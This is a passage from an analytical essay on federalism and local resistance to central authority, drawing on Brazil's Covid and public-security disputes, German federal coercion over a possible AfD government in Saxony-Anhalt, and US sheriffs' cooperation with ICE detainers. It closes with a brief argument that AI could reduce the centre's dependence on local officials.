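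Buying equipment and vaccines was harder. The nine north-eastern states had formed a consortium in 2019 to buy jointly, and in April 2020 it paid about 49 million reais in advance for 300 ventilators from a company that never delivered them. In 2021 it arranged to buy about 37 million doses of the Russian vaccine Sputnik V. The federal medicines regulator first refused the imports, then allowed a small quantity under strict conditions, and the states abandoned the contract. The regulator had scientific objections to the vaccine, so its restrictions were not simply retaliation by the federal government.

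During the Covid-19 pandemic, some Brazilian states obtained their own medical supplies. Maranhão lost several ventilator orders to other buyers and to the federal government. It then brought 107 ventilators from China through Ethiopia and cleared them through its own capital instead of São Paulo. The state of São Paulo had a vaccine laboratory, the Butantan Institute, which had an agreement with the Chinese company Sinovac. In October 2020 President Jair Bolsonaro cancelled his own health minister's plan to buy 46 million doses of the Sinovac vaccine. By January 2021 he had few other doses to offer the public, and the ministry bought them. The country's first vaccination took place in São Paulo, and the state's governor, João Doria, attended.

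Even so, the governors needed the Union's money. From April 2020 the Union sent emergency payments to about 68 million people, and no state could have paid its residents to stay at home on that scale.

In *A partisan pandemic*, Michael Touchton, Felicia Knaul and colleagues (2021) measured how far a governor's politics affected policy. They tracked ten measures, including school closures, mask rules and travel limits, in all 26 states and the Federal District, and combined them in an index of how early and how strictly each government acted. Governors who opposed Bolsonaro generally acted earlier and more strictly than those who supported him. This fits Bulman-Pozen's account of partisan federalism, though the comparison cannot separate the effect of party from other differences between the states. For example, the opposition was strongest in the north-east, where hospitals were poorer and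 governors had more reason to close early. Rondônia is a clear exception to the pattern, since it ranked as the earliest and strictest even though its governor had been elected for the party that Bolsonaro ran with in 2018.

A study of mayors offers firmer evidence that it mattered who was in office. In *Under Pressure*, Raphael Bruce and colleagues (2022) compared municipalities where a woman had narrowly beaten a man in the 2016 election with those where a man had narrowly beaten a woman. Such close results are nearly a matter of chance, so the two groups should otherwise be similar. The towns with women as mayors adopted more restrictions and had fewer deaths, and the difference was larger where Bolsonaro had done well in 2018. This shows that mayors had real room to choose, even where most voters liked the president, though the finding is about gender and doesn't show what effect a mayor's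 party had.

Those voters could still frustrate a mayor. In *More Than Words*, Nicolás Ajzenman, Tiago Cavalcanti and Daniel Da Mata used mobile phone location data to find that people in pro-Bolsonaro municipalities kept their distance less after he publicly dismissed the danger. In Manaus, shopkeepers and their supporters protested in the streets in December 2020 when the governor of Amazonas ordered shops to close. He backed down within a day or so. Less than three weeks later, the city's hospitals ran out of oxygen. The governor had all the legal power that ADI 6341 could give him, but local pressure worked against using it.

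### Right-wing governors and Lula's security amendment

In October 2024 Lula, a political opponent of Caiado, invited the governors to Brasília to discuss a constitutional amendment on public security. Caiado told him that it would invade the states' powers. That December the government issued a decree on police use of force and made federal security grants conditional on compliance, which Caiado called blackmail. American governors facing conditions on their grants have made much the same complaint.

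The dispute became more bitter after 28 October 2025, when Rio's police raided two groups of favelas and more than 120 people died. Rio's governor, Cláudio Castro, complained that the federal government had left his state to fight the gangs alone. The justice minister, Ricardo Lewandowski, answered that a governor who could not cope should ask for the army or federal intervention. Two days after the raid, Castro, Caiado and other right-wing governors announced a "Peace Consortium" to share police intelligence and personnel among their states.

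Meanwhile, Congress was considering Lewandowski's amendment, which would have given the Union exclusive power to legislate on public security. The rapporteur in the lower house, Mendonça Filho, removed that provision. He also changed a clause so that the Union would only provide the means to maintain public security, rather than "maintain" it, according to Diario de Pernambuco's *Câmara aprova em 1º turno PEC da Segurança Pública* (2026). The change suggests that Brasília should pay for policing and leave the states to do it. Exame's *PEC da Segurança* (2026) reported that Mendonça said he wanted cooperation instead of "centralised coordination in Brasília". The house passed his version in March 2026, by 487 votes to 15 in the first round and 461 to 14 in the second.

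The Senate approved the public security amendment on 3 November, shortly after Lula's re-election, by 73 votes to 0 in the first round and 75 to 0 in the second, according to Senado Notícias' *Senado aprova PEC da Segurança Pública sem redução da maioridade penal* (2026). Congress promulgated it as Constitutional Amendment 142 on 3 December 2026, and it took effect immediately. Lula signed an act the same day to create a security ministry under his vice-president, Geraldo Alckmin, according to Câmara dos Deputados' *Promulgada emenda constitucional que fortalece a segurança pública*.

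Both sides could vote for the amendment because each got something. The governors kept command of their police. The federal highway police may help a state's forces when its governor asks, according to Exame's *Câmara aprova PEC da Segurança Pública; texto vai ao Senado* (2026). The federal government must also pass half of the national security and prison funds to states and municipalities. Exame's *PEC da Segurança Pública* (2026) quotes the Senate rapporteur as saying that these transfers are now guaranteed. That should make it harder for the federal government to attach conditions like those in the use-of-force decree.

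The amendment gave the Union a larger role in national security policy, according to Diario de Pernambuco's *Congresso promulga a PEC da Segurança; veja o que muda* (2026). It writes a single national system for public security into the Constitution, with shared data and joint operations. The Union was expected to set general guidelines, with national targets and standard procedures, for the states and cities to carry out, according to Correio Braziliense's *Câmara aprova PEC da Segurança Pública e texto segue ao Senado* (2026). Some of this depends on laws that Congress has yet to pass, so the governors may have to fight over the details again.

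They got these changes by using their allies in Congress to stop the parts they disliked before those became law, so they never had to refuse an order. A president with a firm majority in both houses would have been harder to bargain with.

### German states and the duty of loyalty

Germany's federal government makes most of the important laws but has few people to carry them out, employing only about a tenth of the country's public workers. The states and their municipalities collect most taxes, process citizenship applications and register marriages under federal law. Each state also runs its own police force and chooses its software.

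Germany's unwritten rule of *Bundestreue*, or loyalty to the federation, requires the federal government and the states to consider each other's interests when they use their powers. The Federal Constitutional Court derived it from the structure of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution. In 1958 several towns in Hesse planned referendums on nuclear weapons, although defence is a federal matter. The court found that the state government had broken its duty of loyalty by failing to stop them. Three years later the court applied the rule against the chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, who had set up a national television company after negotiating only with the states led by his own party.

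If a state fails to fulfil its federal duties, Article 37 of Germany's Basic Law allows the federal government to take "the necessary measures" to compel it, a power known as federal coercion. The government first needs the consent of the Bundesrat, the upper house, which requires at least 35 of the state governments' 69 votes. The federal government or its commissioner may then give instructions to every state and its authorities. The need for the other states' consent makes it much harder to carry out a takeover like that of 1932, when the president and chancellor removed the Prussian ministers by decree.

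No federal government has ever used Article 37, though states have given it some cause. In February 2022 Bavaria's premier, Markus Söder, announced that his state would in effect suspend a new federal rule requiring staff in hospitals and care homes to be vaccinated against Covid-19. The federal health minister protested. Bavaria then applied the rule slowly, and it lapsed at the end of the year. Söder led a mainstream conservative party, and the federal government did not want a constitutional crisis over a temporary rule.

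### Saxony-Anhalt in 2026

The prospect of a far-right state government in Germany has raised the question of federal coercion. On 6 September 2026 the Alternative for Germany (AfD) won 43.8 per cent of the vote in Saxony-Anhalt, an eastern state of about two million people, and 39 of the 83 seats in its parliament. No AfD politician has led a state before. According to Infokava, the state's domestic intelligence office classes the AfD's branch there as proven right-wing extremist, a finding the party is challenging in court.

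Stefanie Hubig, the federal justice minister, gave the examples of a state government telling its authorities to stop processing citizenship applications or to stop allowing same-sex marriages. Deutschlandfunk reported that she told newspapers the federal government could take the state to the Constitutional Court in either case. With the Bundesrat's consent, it could also instruct the state's authorities directly to apply the law. Chancellor Friedrich Merz promised to correct any breach of the constitution and mentioned migration policy in particular.

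Lawyers expect disputes to go to the courts before any coercion. Anna-Bettina Kaiser, a law professor in Berlin, told the broadcaster Deutsche Welle that the threshold for coercion is extremely high and that people generally assume a state will obey the Constitutional Court, according to the Polish weekly Do Rzeczy. If a state did not obey, the federal government could appoint a commissioner to give it binding instructions. Lawyers have also discussed withholding some federal money, though Article 37 lists no sanctions. Saxony-Anhalt would keep its vote in the Bundesrat even on a motion to coerce it.

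Parties from Merz's Christian Democrats (CDU) to the Left support using Article 37 if necessary. Thorsten Frei, who leads the CDU's joint parliamentary group with Söder's party, called it a last resort. The Left and the Greens also want the Constitutional Court to examine whether to ban the AfD, according to *SPD, Grüne und Linke offen für Bundeszwang in Sachsen-Anhalt*. In *Der Bundeszwang wird gegen die AfD nicht funktionieren*, the columnist Prantl argued that federal coercion would not work against an AfD government and noted that lawyers had until then regarded Article 37 as a dead letter.

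Hubig's examples are the easy cases, because a court can strike down a written order to break the law. A state that wanted fewer new citizens could instead leave posts in its citizenship offices empty and let the files pile up. German offices are often slow even when nobody intends it. An applicant can sue an office that has not decided after three months, but each applicant has to bring a separate case. A federal commissioner could order the offices to work faster but would still need staff to do the work. The federal government could in theory call on staff from other states, because Article 37 covers every state's authorities, but nobody has tried this either.

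A state can also lawfully do things the federal government would dislike. For example, it may withdraw from the treaties that fund public broadcasting, as the AfD has long wanted. Article 37 would not apply because the state would not be breaching any duty.

State employees may be a more immediate obstacle to an unlawful order. Hubig reminded them that they swear an oath to the constitution and must raise objections internally if they think an instruction is illegal. Under German civil service law, an official who objects goes first to a superior and then to the next one up. If both confirm the instruction, the official must carry it out, unless doing so would be a recognisable offence or violate human dignity. This procedure protects officials who object, but it stops few orders by itself. For example, a clerk told to put citizenship files at the bottom of the pile would probably have to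 do so.

Hans-Jürgen Papier, a former president of Germany's Constitutional Court, warned against alarm, saying that democracy as such was not in danger, that an AfD government would have to respect the rule of law and the federal order like any other, and that nothing at present suggested the party could break that order. A dispute in Thuringia supports his view. In September 2024 the AfD member chairing the first session of the state's new parliament refused to let the other parties vote on its rules. The state's constitutional court ruled against him, and he complied at the next sitting, two days after the first. But that dispute involved only one official and one legal question. Papier's argument is weaker against slow administration, which may never produce a clear breach.

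The AfD has responded by appealing to voters. Its leader in the state, Ulrich Siegmund, claimed a clear mandate, ruled out a coalition built on large compromises, and said new elections might give the party 50 or 55 per cent, according to Deutschlandfunk's *AfD-Spitzenkandidat Siegmund sieht klaren Regierungsauftrag* (2026). He has also offered to work with anyone who wants a fundamental change of policy. A state mandate would not release his government from federal law, but if he became premier, it would give him the same local standing that Faubus had in Arkansas.

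Saxony-Anhalt still had no new premier on 4 December 2026, when Stritzel wrote in *Germany* that its parliament would vote on 8 December. Sven Schulze of the CDU was staying on as caretaker. Siegmund, the AfD's candidate, was three votes short of the 42 needed to win either of the first two ballots. If neither ballot elects a premier, parliament must decide within 14 days whether to call new elections. If it decides against them, a candidate can win a third ballot with a simple majority of the votes cast, according to Deutschlandfunk's *AfD reicht Wahlvorschlag für Siegmund offiziell ein* (2026).

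The Sahra Wagenknecht Alliance, a small party with five seats, planned to abstain. That would leave 39 AfD members facing 39 from the CDU, the Social Democrats, the Greens and the Left in a secret ballot. In October, an AfD politician had become speaker with 48 votes, at least four of which came from other parties, because the AfD and the Wagenknecht Alliance had only 44 members between them. Later that month, 14 of the 15 CDU members backed a plan to leave the chamber before the vote for premier, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Sachsen-Anhalt* (2026). Leaving would have stopped any of them from secretly voting for Siegmund, but in a third ballot it would also have left him with 39 votes against 24. By December the CDU group was divided about what to do.

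### May the centre order a state's officials to act?

American law gives a plain no, however small the task. Washington can pay states to help or send its own people.

In Brazil the president cannot command a governor's police either. In September 2020 Bolsonaro's government sent the National Force to land reform settlements in Bahia without the governor's consent, and the Supreme Court ordered it to withdraw. The National Force consists largely of police officers lent by the states, so the federal government depends on the states even for its own force. But the Brazilian Congress can place duties on the states by law. In 2008 it required states and municipalities to pay public school teachers a minimum salary. Five governors sued, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in 2011. An American law that set pay only for state government employees would probably fail under the rule against commandeering.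 Many Brazilian municipalities have still paid teachers less than the minimum for years.

German states carry out most federal laws on their own responsibility, and the federal government may check only whether they do so lawfully. In a few fields, such as nuclear power, they act on the federation's behalf, and a federal minister may tell a state minister what to do. After the Chernobyl disaster, North Rhine-Westphalia held back approval for a new type of reactor at Kalkar. The federal environment minister sent the state an instruction in 1988, which it challenged in the Constitutional Court. In 1990 the court ruled that a state must follow such an instruction even if it believes the content is unlawful. The state can object only that the federal government had no right to give the instruction or gave it improperly.

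By then the state had delayed the reactor for years, the project had cost billions of marks and the electricity companies were losing interest. The federal government abandoned the project in March 1991, ten months after winning the right to give the order.

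## Statistical studies and surveys of local officials

Researchers can count how often local officials refuse detainers, and study those who complied as well as those who refused, because ICE has sent the same request to thousands of jails and its records show whom it then took into custody. Thompson (2020), in *How Partisan Is Local Law Enforcement?*, reports that about 110,000 detainers in 2008 led to about 80,000 people entering ICE custody, or 73 per cent. In 2014, 83,000 detainers led to 39,000 people entering custody, or 47 per cent.

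These records measure refusal imperfectly, because ICE sometimes fails to collect a person the jail was willing to hold. They also cover only one kind of request in one country.

### What refusing detainers changed

Hausman (2020), in *Sanctuary policies reduce deportations without increasing crime*, studied what happened when counties stopped holding people for ICE. His data covered 369,388 deportations between November 2008 and December 2015 that began with a local arrest, according to a summary by the Stanford Immigration Policy Lab (2020), to which he belonged. He focused on 296 large counties, where more than four fifths of these deportations started. Between 2010 and 2015, 140 of these counties adopted a policy against honouring ICE detainers or came under a similar state policy. Hausman compared them with the other 156, before and after the change.

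Deportations that followed a local arrest fell by about a third in the sanctuary counties. They fell by half for people with no criminal convictions and did not measurably change for people with convictions for violent crimes. Many of the policies let jails honour detainers for violent offenders. These offenders are also more likely to be in state prisons, where ICE can easily find them before their release.

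Hausman estimated that the policies prevented about 22,300 deportations between 2013 and 2015. About 3,300 of the people who avoided deportation had never been convicted of a crime. The other roughly 85 per cent had at least one conviction, though generally not for violence.

He also looked at crime in 224 large counties that reported their figures every month. Sanctuary policies had no detectable effect on crime rates, which counts against the claim that they endanger the public. If the policies had made immigrants more willing to come forward as witnesses, they should also have helped the police solve crimes, but they didn't.

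Hausman assumes that deportations would have followed similar trends in both groups of counties without the policies. If ICE moved officers from sanctuary counties to more cooperative ones, deportations would have risen in the comparison group, and his estimate that the policies cut deportations by a third would be too high. His data also end before Donald Trump's first presidency. Hausman has worked for, and still advises, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which opposes many deportation policies. The lab says that work is separate from this study.

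Critics of sanctuary policies point to the people whom jails released. Jessica Vaughan of the Center for Immigration Studies, which favours lower immigration, obtained more recent ICE records. In *Sanctuary Jurisdiction Policies and Federalism* (2026), she told a Senate subcommittee that jails declined a detainer or gave ICE too little notice of a release in more than 26,000 cases between October 2022 and February 2025. More than half were in California. Virginia's jails declined or ignored 1,698 detainers, over two thirds of them in Fairfax County.

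In 2024 the Fairfax jail released six people ICE wanted, two with earlier homicide convictions and four facing homicide charges. Vaughan also described a man the county released in 2025 despite a detainer. By her account, he shot another man dead in his home the next day.

Hausman's results don't rule out such cases, since an average over 140 counties can stay flat even if some releases have disastrous results. But Vaughan's figures don't show how many of the 26,000 people ICE later caught, and they include no comparison with how often people reoffended after leaving jails that do cooperate. She also cites Tom Homan's 2017 claim that more than 10,000 people had been rearrested after release under sanctuary policies, but nobody can calculate a rearrest rate without the total number released.

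In *Sanctuary Policies*, presented to a House subcommittee in June, Pierce (2026) defended limits on local cooperation with ICE. She directs social policy at Third Way, a centre-left think tank. She argued that ICE can still find people in sanctuary counties, because every jail's fingerprints go through federal databases, and that it can arrest them without local help. Three quarters of local police departments have fewer than 25 sworn officers, while Congress has given ICE $113.5 billion on top of its normal budget through 2029. Her argument about resources is stronger than her argument that cooperation makes witnesses trust the police less, given what Hausman found about solving crimes.

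### How counties responded to federal pressure

In mid-2011 the Obama administration told ICE to focus on immigrants accused of serious crimes. Deportations for minor offences then fell by 53 per cent, as expected, but deportations for serious offences also fell, by 28 per cent. To explain this, Ciancio and García-Jimeno (2022), in *The Political Economy of Immigration Enforcement*, consider whether ICE ignored its instructions, counties resisted more, or the police were arresting different people.

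The two economists followed cases from arrest to deportation. ICE automatically received the fingerprints of everyone local police booked, so a county could not hide them. ICE decided whether to send a detainer, the jail decided whether to comply, and an immigration court decided whether to deport. ICE could also go to the jail without sending a detainer.

Their main difficulty was that a county's compliance rate can fall even if the county doesn't change its behaviour. Suppose a county agrees with ICE about some of the people ICE wants and objects to handing over others. Let *a* be the number of agreed cases for every disputed one, and let *g* be the share of disputed cases in which the county complies anyway. If it always complies in the agreed cases, its compliance rate is

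(*a* + *g*) / (1 + *a*).

With invented values of *a* = 1 and *g* = 0.4, the rate is 70 per cent. It drops to 60 per cent if the county becomes more stubborn and *g* falls to 0.2. It also drops to 60 per cent if *g* stays at 0.4 but ICE asks for more people whom the county wants to keep, so that *a* falls to 0.5. Ciancio and García-Jimeno separated these explanations by using the later stages of each case, including the courts' decisions, and by using cases in which ICE had sent no detainer.

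They found that in serious cases ICE became 9 percentage points more likely to send a detainer for a person it wanted, and counties became 11 points less likely to comply in disputed cases. Before the change, there was about one agreed case for every three disputed ones, and afterwards about one for every four.

About 80 per cent of the counties reduced their efforts when ICE increased its own. When federal effort rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it normally varied), local effort fell by 1.2 standard deviations for minor offences and by 0.6 for serious ones. The counties that pushed back hardest tended to be the most Democratic. For minor offences, counties with larger Hispanic populations pushed back less, which Ciancio and García-Jimeno found surprising.

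Local resistance only partly offset the federal effort. Ciancio and García-Jimeno estimate that, despite the resistance, deportations for serious offences would have risen in 78 per cent of their county observations if the mix of cases had stayed the same. They attribute the actual fall to a change in the people entering the system. They also found that ICE was very good at directing its efforts towards counties where it could expect cooperation. Such a shift would exaggerate Hausman's estimate.

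Nobody can directly observe which cases a county objected to, so all these results depend on the model. It assumes, for example, that courts treat similar people alike regardless of how ICE took them into custody. The study also leaves out most small and rural counties, which had too few cases. A change in California law gives the model some support. In January 2014 the state restricted its jails' cooperation with ICE over less serious offences. The model was not given any information about this law, but its estimate of local effort on minor offences fell sharply in California that year, while the estimate for serious offences followed the rest of the country.

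Since 2025 ICE has relied less on jails for its arrests. Kang-Brown and Nam-Sonenstein (2025), in *New ICE arrest data show the power of state and local governments*, still called jails and local police key to the deportation campaign, because they let ICE arrest people already in custody. But Blair and Hausman (2026) found that ICE's arrests in January 2026 were 4.4 times as high as in the last six months of the Biden administration, while transfers from jails and prisons only about doubled. Those transfers used to provide most of ICE's arrests. These figures imply that their share fell by more than half, so a jail that refuses to cooperate can prevent a smaller share of arrests than before.

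The New York Times (2026) examined the 18 states that Trump had targeted over their sanctuary policies and found extensive cooperation on people convicted of serious crimes. Monthly transfers to ICE had risen sharply in all but one of these states.

Large differences between states remained. According to the Washington Examiner's *State by state*, ICE arrested more than 94,000 people in Texas between 20 January 2025 and 10 March 2026, and about 33,500 in California, which has more unauthorised immigrants. These arrests equalled 5.7 per cent of the estimated unauthorised population in Texas and 1.9 per cent in California. Andrew Arthur, a former immigration judge, told the Examiner that California's sanctuary policies explained the difference.

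He is probably partly right. News From The States found that ICE's arrest rates in local jails were generally highest in states that limit or ban sanctuary policies, such as Wyoming and Alabama. But New Mexico was also among the top five, despite its limits on cooperation. A simple comparison of Texas with California also can't separate the effect of state policy from the effect of where ICE chose to send its officers.

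### The sheriff's party

If party drives resistance, as Bulman-Pozen and Riker's work suggests, Democratic sheriffs should turn down more detainers than Republican ones. Thompson tested this using more than 3,200 sheriff elections between 2003 and 2016 and detainer records up to 2015.

Simply comparing Democratic and Republican sheriffs would mislead, because they tend to serve different sorts of county. Thompson instead compared counties where a Democrat had barely won with counties where a Republican had, much as Bruce and colleagues did with male and female mayors in Brazil. In simplified form, he estimated

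compliance = *f*(Democratic vote share) + *τ* × (1 if the Democrat won, 0 if not) + error,

where *f* is a smooth curve and *τ* is any sudden jump at 50 per cent of the vote. Economists and political scientists call this a regression discontinuity design.

He found almost no jump in compliance. In one typical estimate, Democratic sheriffs complied about 2 percentage points less often than Republicans, well within the margin of error. His preferred estimate allowed for a gap of about 10 points at most. ICE did not seem to send Democratic sheriffs fewer requests either, so the small gap wasn't a result of ICE avoiding sheriffs who would refuse.

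The result is surprising because almost everyone else was divided by party over immigration. Members of Congress from evenly balanced districts voted along party lines on whether to punish places that did not cooperate with ICE. In 2016, ordinary Republicans were 44 percentage points more likely than ordinary Democrats in the same county to want the government to identify and deport unauthorised immigrants.

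Thompson's best explanation is that sheriffs come from the same profession. More than 95 per cent had worked in law enforcement before taking office, and fourteen states require such experience. He re-examined a 2012 survey in which the political scientists Emily Farris and Mirya Holman asked sheriffs whether the police should ask people about their immigration status. The gap between the parties was less than 10 points among sheriffs, compared with nearly 50 among the public in the same counties. The gap was smaller among sheriffs mostly because Democratic sheriffs were more conservative on the subject than other Democrats.

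Only 37 per cent of the elections in Thompson's sample had both a Democrat and a Republican on the ballot, and his main estimates use at most 688 elections. These estimates apply mainly to closely divided counties, though a second method that covered more places gave similar results. The bigger problem is that nearly all the detainers date from Obama's presidency, when a Republican sheriff who cooperated was helping a Democratic president.

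Thompson used lists of cooperation agreements and sanctuary policies from 2018 to compare two extreme possibilities: that party made no difference, or that only Republicans signed agreements and only Democrats adopted sanctuary policies. Starting from even odds, he estimated the probability of no difference as 48 to 78 per cent, depending on the method. This is weak evidence, and it is of little use for judging whether there was a moderate party gap.

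Thompson isolated the effect of the sheriff's party, while Ciancio and García-Jimeno looked at the politics of the whole county, so their findings don't necessarily conflict. A strongly Democratic county or state can restrict its jails whatever the sheriff's party. After California passed its law, its sheriffs' compliance rate fell by about 40 percentage points in a year, while the rate elsewhere hardly moved. That drop is about twenty times the 2-point difference between the parties.

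Sheriff elections had become more partisan by 2018. The political scientist Daniel Hopkins describes a nationalisation of politics, in which local disputes come to follow national ones and people lose interest in state and local politics. In *The Increasingly United States* (2018), he showed that counties' votes for governor increasingly match their votes for president.

Zoorob (2020), in *Going National*, argued that immigration had brought national politics into sheriff elections and made people more interested in them. Sheriffs run jails, and a 287(g) agreement with ICE gave challengers an easy way to connect a sheriff to Trump. In Wake County, North Carolina, the winner had promised to end the county's agreement. His campaign spent about $15,000, while the ACLU spent $140,000 on the race. In Los Angeles County, where party labels don't appear on the ballot, a sheriff lost re-election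 for the first time in more than a century, to a challenger who let voters know he was a Democrat.

Incumbent sheriffs who run again normally win more than 90 per cent of the time. Zoorob counted about a dozen races in 2018 in which the press described immigration as the main issue, and incumbents lost more than half of them. The sample is small, and reporters may have been more likely to notice races in which the sheriff was at risk of losing. In most counties, sheriffs did not lose over immigration. Vermont, a Democratic state, kept its mainly Republican sheriffs, and Mississippi kept its mainly Democratic ones.

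Two suburban Colorado sheriffs, both Republicans without a scandal, lost that year because it was a good year for Democrats. Voters replaced them with Democrats from a small town's police force.

The number of 287(g) agreements has since grown sharply. NPR's *Little-used ICE agreements with local police have exploded under Trump* (2026) counted 1,412 in force on 13 February 2026, more than 1,130 of them dating from 2025. *Mapping 1,200 ICE Partnerships*, by the newsletter writer maxwellcommons, found that two thirds of the agreements in force in December 2025 were with sheriffs and other county agencies.

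Participation in ICE's agreements with local police appears strongly partisan. Ground News' *Little-Used ICE Agreements with Local Police Have Exploded Under Trump* cited a count by the conservative Daily Caller News Foundation, which found that only 68 of more than 1,350 participating agencies were in Democratic states and 88 in swing states. Nearly nine in ten were in Republican states.

But these figures can't overturn Thompson's result, because they group agencies by their state's politics, not by the sheriff's party. Texas, Florida, North Carolina and Georgia have the most agreements, and all four require sheriffs by law to help ICE in some way. California and Illinois forbid such agreements. A Democratic sheriff in Florida or a Republican one in Illinois therefore has little room to follow their party.

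State politicians have also been changing the rules. The Daily Caller News Foundation reported that Governor Abigail Spanberger of Virginia, a Democrat, ordered state agencies in February 2026 to end five agreements they had signed under her Republican predecessor. In Maryland, sheriffs from across the state opposed a bill that would stop counties from signing such agreements. A fair test of whether party matters would look only at states that let sheriffs choose whether to sign.

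A sheriff's agreement with ICE can also affect police forces that have not signed one. Richard Jones, the sheriff of Butler County, Ohio, told The Marshall Project (2026), a news organisation that covers criminal justice, that 44 of his deputies had ICE training, about a quarter of his law enforcement staff. Officers from other police departments in the county call those deputies when they stop someone. A town's officers may therefore send people to ICE through the sheriff even if their own chief has decided against an agreement.

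### Officials with local roots

Studies of embeddedness outside the United States show that central governments weigh officials' local ties when deciding where to post them. Kenya's presidents long ruled the countryside through district commissioners and other officers whom they could appoint and move as they liked. In *The Strategic Shuffle* (2017), the political scientist Mai Hassan examined about 8,000 postings from the 1990s, when President Daniel arap Moi faced multi-party elections. Moi's government sent officers from his ethnic group to areas that either side might win, and kept officers from the opposition's ethnic groups out of those areas.

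Hassan's book *Regime Threats and State Solutions* (2020) goes back to Kenya's independence and distinguishes an officer's loyalty to the president from his ties to the people he governs. The country's leaders tended to post officers with local ties where they wanted to win people over, and outsiders where they expected to need force. An officer with friends and relatives in a district may be reluctant to have its residents beaten or evicted. The postings are good evidence of what presidents believed about local ties, but weaker evidence that they were right, because officers who might have refused such orders were usually posted elsewhere.

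In China the Communist Party's central leadership appoints the party secretaries who run the provinces. Petra Persson and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya, in *The Limits of Career Concerns in Federalism* (2016), compared secretaries who had risen within the province they governed with secretaries who had made their careers elsewhere. Both groups depended on Beijing for their next promotion, but those who had risen locally spent relatively more on schools and health care and less on construction. Persson and Zhuravskaya concluded that these secretaries were looking after the lower-ranking provincial officials who had helped them rise.

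So local ties can influence officials even when the centre controls their careers, though spending more on schools is a much milder act than defying an order. Beijing also doesn't assign secretaries at random, and may prefer a local when a province is calm and an outsider when it wants something built.

Two studies of the Indian Administrative Service, the elite national corps whose members run India's districts, reached opposite conclusions about whether officers' local ties are good for the public. Rikhil Bhavnani and Alexander Lee, in *Local Embeddedness and Bureaucratic Performance* (2018), found that more villages gained high schools under officers serving in their home state. The benefit appeared only in districts with enough literacy and newspaper readership for the public to hold officers to account.

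Guo Xu, Marianne Bertrand and Robin Burgess studied the same service in *Social Proximity and Bureaucrat Performance* (2018). They used a rule that assigns new officers to states and gives the officers little choice. People who dealt with the officers rated those serving in their home states as more corrupt and less able to withstand improper political pressure.

Both results could be true. An officer who knows a district well might get its school built and also give the contract to a cousin. One study counted schools, while the other relied on officers' reputations, which may be unfair to an officer whose relatives are well known. "Local" is also a crude label in both studies, because the largest Indian states have more people than most countries.

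Neither study measured resistance to the national government. But much of the improper pressure on Indian officers comes from state politicians, who may be able to reach an officer through his home connections. Local ties might therefore make an official more willing to resist the national government but less able to resist the politicians who run his own state. In Kenya, where the pressure came from the president, local ties worried the central government, but in India they seem to have helped state politicians.

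### What sheriffs believe and whom voters trust

More than 500 sheriffs answered Farris and Holman's 2012 survey. Their 2017 paper, *All Politics Is Local?*, reported that a sheriff's own attitude to immigrants helped predict how readily the office checked people's immigration status. The sheriffs described their own practices, and some may have adopted opinions to suit an existing policy.

Farris and Holman surveyed sheriffs again with journalists from the Marshall Project, who published the results in October 2022. More than 500 sheriffs replied, about one in six nationwide. Over 200 of them agreed that they had more authority within their county than the state or federal government.

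No court accepts the idea that sheriffs can overrule the federal government. Richard Mack, one of the two sheriffs who won the *Printz* case in 1997, has promoted it for years through an association he founded. But *Printz* lets sheriffs decline to do work for the federal government, which is a much smaller power than overruling it.

The survey probably exaggerates how common the belief is if sheriffs who felt strongly about their authority were more likely to reply. If every sheriff who didn't reply disagreed, only the 200, about 7 per cent of all sheriffs, would hold it. We also can't tell from the belief which orders a sheriff would refuse. A sheriff can think he outranks the president and still sign an agreement with ICE because he likes the policy.

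Voters trust local government more than national government, much as Hamilton predicted. In a Gallup poll in September 2023, 67 per cent of Americans had at least a fair amount of trust in their local government, compared with 59 per cent for their state government and 32 per cent for Congress. The gap was smaller in the 30 countries that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) surveyed that year, where 45 per cent of people had high or moderately high trust in local government and 39 per cent in the national government.

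Americans' trust in Washington also depends on who is president. The Pew Research Center found in September 2025 that 9 per cent of Democrats and 26 per cent of Republicans trusted the federal government to do what is right most of the time, whereas Democrats had been the more trusting party under Biden.

A mayor who refuses a federal demand probably benefits from this difference in trust, but the pollsters did not ask about refusal. Someone may trust the town council because it repairs the roads and still want it to obey the president. If Hopkins is right that people pay less attention to local politics than they used to, some may trust local government partly because they don't follow it closely.

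### How independent are they?

Survey statisticians have a formula for how much linked answers are worth. Interviewing 58 people from one village tells a pollster less than interviewing 58 people from all over the country, because neighbours tend to give similar answers. If *r* is the correlation between any two people's answers, *n* people are worth only

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. If the correlation between the decisions of California's 58 registrars were 0.02, they would be worth about 27 independent officials. At 0.1 they would be worth about nine, and at 0.4 between two and three. These correlations are invented, but they show that even quite weak links between officials remove much of the benefit of having so many.

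Until 2015, party seems to have contributed very little to that correlation among sheriffs. Most of the variation in compliance was between sheriffs of the same party. Thompson reports that compliance rates had a standard deviation of 18 percentage points among sheriffs who received more than 80 detainers. If half the sheriffs belonged to each party, a 2-point gap between the parties would explain about 0.3 per cent of the variation, and even the 10-point gap that he could not quite exclude would explain only about 8 per cent.

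This doesn't make the sheriffs independent of one another. Sheriffs of both parties had spent their careers in the same profession and held similar views about immigration enforcement, so they might all have misjudged an order in the same way. When California changed its law, its sheriffs changed their practices together. A state legislature can shift the decisions of all its counties at once, toward refusal or away from it.

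The links between sheriffs have probably become stronger since then. National organisations pay for local campaigns, and a bad year for the president's party can remove sheriffs in several states at once, regardless of their own records. State laws on 287(g) agreements have also diverged further between Republican and Democratic states. Sheriffs in the same state are now likely to face the same rules on working with ICE whatever their party, while Democratic sheriffs in Florida and Illinois face opposite rules.

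Sheriffs still have some freedom within those rules, such as how many deputies to train or how quickly to answer ICE's calls. Researchers could test whether sheriffs now use this freedom along party lines by repeating Thompson's comparison of close elections, using detainer records from 2025 and 2026 in the states that still leave sheriffs a choice.

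## Arguments that AI would let the centre do without local officials

By early 2026 ICE depended less on county jails than it had under President Biden, because it was making far more arrests by other means. This took a very large budget. If AI made it cheap to replace local help in this way, refusals by sheriffs and clerks would matter little to the centre.

The argument is that local officials' refusals have force because the centre needs their labour and knowledge, and that AI can supply both. If so, refusals will lose their force even if every local office survives.

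Suppose a task in some county is worth *v* to the centre, and doing it without the county's help would cost *c*. If the county refuses, the centre can give up the task and lose *v*, or do it alone and pay *c*. It will choose the smaller loss. For the EPA's car tests both amounts were large, so the states had leverage. In the dispute over Maine's food programmes *v* was close to zero. When the FBI opened its computerised background checks, *c* fell sharply, and so did the practical value of the right Sheriff Printz had won.

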